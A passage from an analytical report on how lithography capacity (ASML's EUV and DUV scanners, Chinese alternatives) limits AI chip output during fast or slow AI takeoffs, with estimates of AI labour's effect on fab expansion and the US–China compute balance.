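| Nanoimprint | None | Perhaps one DRAM layer, freeing 8% of EUV passes | Several memory layers | Defects and templates | Scanners for other layers |
| SMIC's multipatterning | Growth within China | Perhaps 100,000 wafers a month | Depends on servicing and spares | Over twice the B200's silicon | Servicing, parts and scanners |
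| Chinese immersion scanners | Test machines | Coarser layers | Possibly 7 nm in volume | As for SMIC, or worse | Nothing new |
| Chinese EUV | None | None | Probably small volumes | Unknown, probably high | Nothing new |
| Direct writing | Prototypes | Prototypes | Special chips | Far too slow for volume | Scanners for other layers |
| X-ray lithography | None | Samples at most | Possible but unproven | Unknown | Scanners for coarser layers |

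Almost every option that could add much leading-edge chip output within three years depends on ASML's scanners or servicing. An EUV shortage would therefore increase demand for ASML's immersion scanners before it created a market for a rival.

Some of these gains multiply, so moving five exposures to DUV and putting cache on separate dies could together double the number of accelerators made with the same EUV fleet (1.33 × 1.5). But doubling the number of logic dies doubles the demand for HBM, and memory makers use the same EUV scanners.

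### What AI labour could speed up

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung chip factory in the United States, estimates the effect of an AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. Capacity at 7 nm and below would grow by about 17 to 18% a year, up from a baseline of 14%. After three years, the world would have only 8 to 11% more of this capacity than without the AI. The engineer calls the estimate a guess based on experience.

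The AI would be most useful for finding the causes of defects, choosing process settings and planning new factories. It could also train technicians, who are in short supply. But a wafer takes months to pass through a factory, and leading chipmakers have historically needed one to two years of repeated runs to bring a new process to a good yield. Simulation cannot yet replace those runs because the steps interact in ways nobody fully understands; for example, a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350.

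A simple formula shows how much the physical work matters. If a share s of a project's time goes on work that AI can do ten times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s / 10)

The project runs 1.2 times as fast if s is 20%, 1.8 times as fast if s is 50%, and 3.6 times as fast if s is 80%. To mass-produce chips with its own EUV scanners by 2030, China would have to work 2.4 times as fast as ASML and its customers did, which requires s to be about 65%. That seems too high for a project with so much physical work.

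AI could also reduce the number of physical experiments engineers need, as the AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to learn more from each one. Testing a mirror's lifetime would still take as long, but engineers might have to test fewer failed designs one after another.

Robots might add little to the output of existing factories. The Samsung engineer points out that advanced factories already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repair, and expects even perfectly reliable humanoid robots to raise output by less than 1%. Robots could be more useful for building factories and making tools, where people still do much of the work.

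The engineer's baseline now looks too low, because the EUV fleet is already growing faster than the 18% a year the engineer expected even with AI doing all the office work. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that ASML is under pressure to expand because its customers keep raising their forecasts. Patel thinks ASML and Zeiss expanded slowly partly because they did not believe demand would grow so much.

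ASML could make more scanners a year by assembling more at once, even if each took as long to build as it does now. The engineer puts assembly at four to five months, so at 80 scanners a year ASML has about 30 in assembly at any time. To make 200 a year, it would need room and staff for about 75. Xinhua reports that ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026.

ASML's suppliers would have to expand as well. The light source comes from San Diego and the stage that moves the mask from Connecticut, while Zeiss makes the mirrors in Germany. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss work on the mirrors, all highly specialised. AI could help train more specialists, but they would also need polishing and measuring machines and practice on real mirrors.

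Construction schedules for new chip factories also seem to have some slack. The factories take two to four years to build, according to the engineer, but concrete needs only about a month to reach full strength. Better planning could shorten much of the remaining time, which includes waiting for tools and doing jobs in sequence. If AI could cut a three-year project to two, chipmakers could install new scanners a year earlier.

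*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that rapid growth in physical production would start later than rapid growth in AI capabilities and proceed more slowly. It gives two reasons: robot technology doubles in efficiency only every one to four years, and robots take longer to build more robots than AI takes to improve AI. In the first phase it describes, AI directs human workers and makes them much more productive. For scanners, that would mean AI helping today's suppliers expand before robots could replace their skilled staff.

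### A takeoff of months or of several years

New scanners would come too late to add chips during a takeoff lasting only months. The Samsung engineer estimates that assembling an EUV scanner and setting it up in a factory takes seven to nine months. The first wafers then take about three months to make. By Epoch AI's estimate, the finished AI chips ship about 16 weeks after the factory makes the logic dies. Even if every part were in stock and the factory had space, the first extra chips would ship 14 to 16 months after assembly began.

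Over such a short period the tool limit would be almost absolute, but it would not stop a takeoff. AI companies could still improve their software and get a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. A developer with 10% of it could therefore quadruple its supply without new chips, if others sold or rented theirs. This source of growth shrinks as the leading developers' share rises.

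Factory capacity now used for phone and PC chips would help in the second half of a one-year takeoff. If a factory already ran the right process, wafers switched to an existing AI chip would take about seven months to become finished products. Using 7 nm lines or moving layers to DUV would take longer, because both require new designs and masks.

A takeoff of several years would give the industry time to expand, but annual production starts small compared with the existing fleet. Suppose ASML has 350 scanners in the field at the end of 2026, adds 80 in 2027 and then increases production by 30% a year. The fleet would reach about 670 by the end of 2029. If AI labour and unlimited money let ASML make 200 in 2028 and 300 in 2029 instead, the fleet would reach 930. Production in 2029 would be more than twice as high as in the first case, but the fleet would be only about 40% larger.

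Improving the scanners already in use can add output sooner than building new ones. ASML's planned 1,000 W light source would raise throughput by about half by 2030. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports that Intel, Samsung and TSMC have agreed on a technology change that could increase chip production on High-NA machines by 40%.

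Better chip designs also get more work from each wafer. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. The first measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which can limit agents more than arithmetic does. The supply of AI labour can therefore grow even if the supply of wafers is fixed, particularly if AI improves both the chips and the software.

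Over several years, the tool limit therefore seems more likely to slow growth in chip output than to stop it. DUV layers, separate cache dies and faster scanners could each raise the output of the EUV fleet by a third to a half. Even if chipmakers could combine all three, they would get a one-time gain that roughly tripled output. If demand for computing kept growing at its recent rate of 2.5 times a year, it would absorb that gain in about 14 months.

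### The world's total and the balance with China

Chipmaking routes that add little to the world's AI computing power could still change what China can do. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. If Huawei had doubled its expected 2026 production, the increase would have equalled less than 4% of Nvidia's output that year, but Chinese companies would have had far more chips that no foreign government could withhold.

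Smuggling and imports matter at least as much to China's current total. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Those chips were made with EUV scanners outside China, so controls on lithography alone would not have stopped them.

In a takeoff of months, the United States would start with a large advantage in installed chips, and China could not build tools fast enough to reduce it. China could only use its existing chips better, obtain more from abroad and make accelerators on wafers that would otherwise go to phone chips. Over several years, keeping its ASML scanners serviced and securing HBM would matter more than its EUV prototype. Europe 2031 expects China's share of the world's AI computing, measured by power use, to rise from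 11% to 15% by 2031. This measure overstates China's share because its chips are less efficient. Measured by performance, Europe 2031 puts China's current share at about 5%.

An EUV shortage elsewhere could also make DUV immersion scanners harder for China to get. If TSMC, Samsung and Intel moved layers to DUV, they would compete with Chinese chipmakers for these scanners. ASML would then lose less from a ban on sales to China, which would weaken the commercial argument against one.

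A later takeoff would suit China better. Patel expects the United States and its allies to pull ahead if AI soon earns enough to pay for ever larger investments, but sees no reason why China could not catch up if progress is slow. By the late 2030s, China might be making advanced chips in volume with its own scanners. A war over Taiwan could change the balance much sooner. Patel estimates that without Taiwan's factories, the world could add only 10 to 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year at the end of the decade, instead of hundreds.
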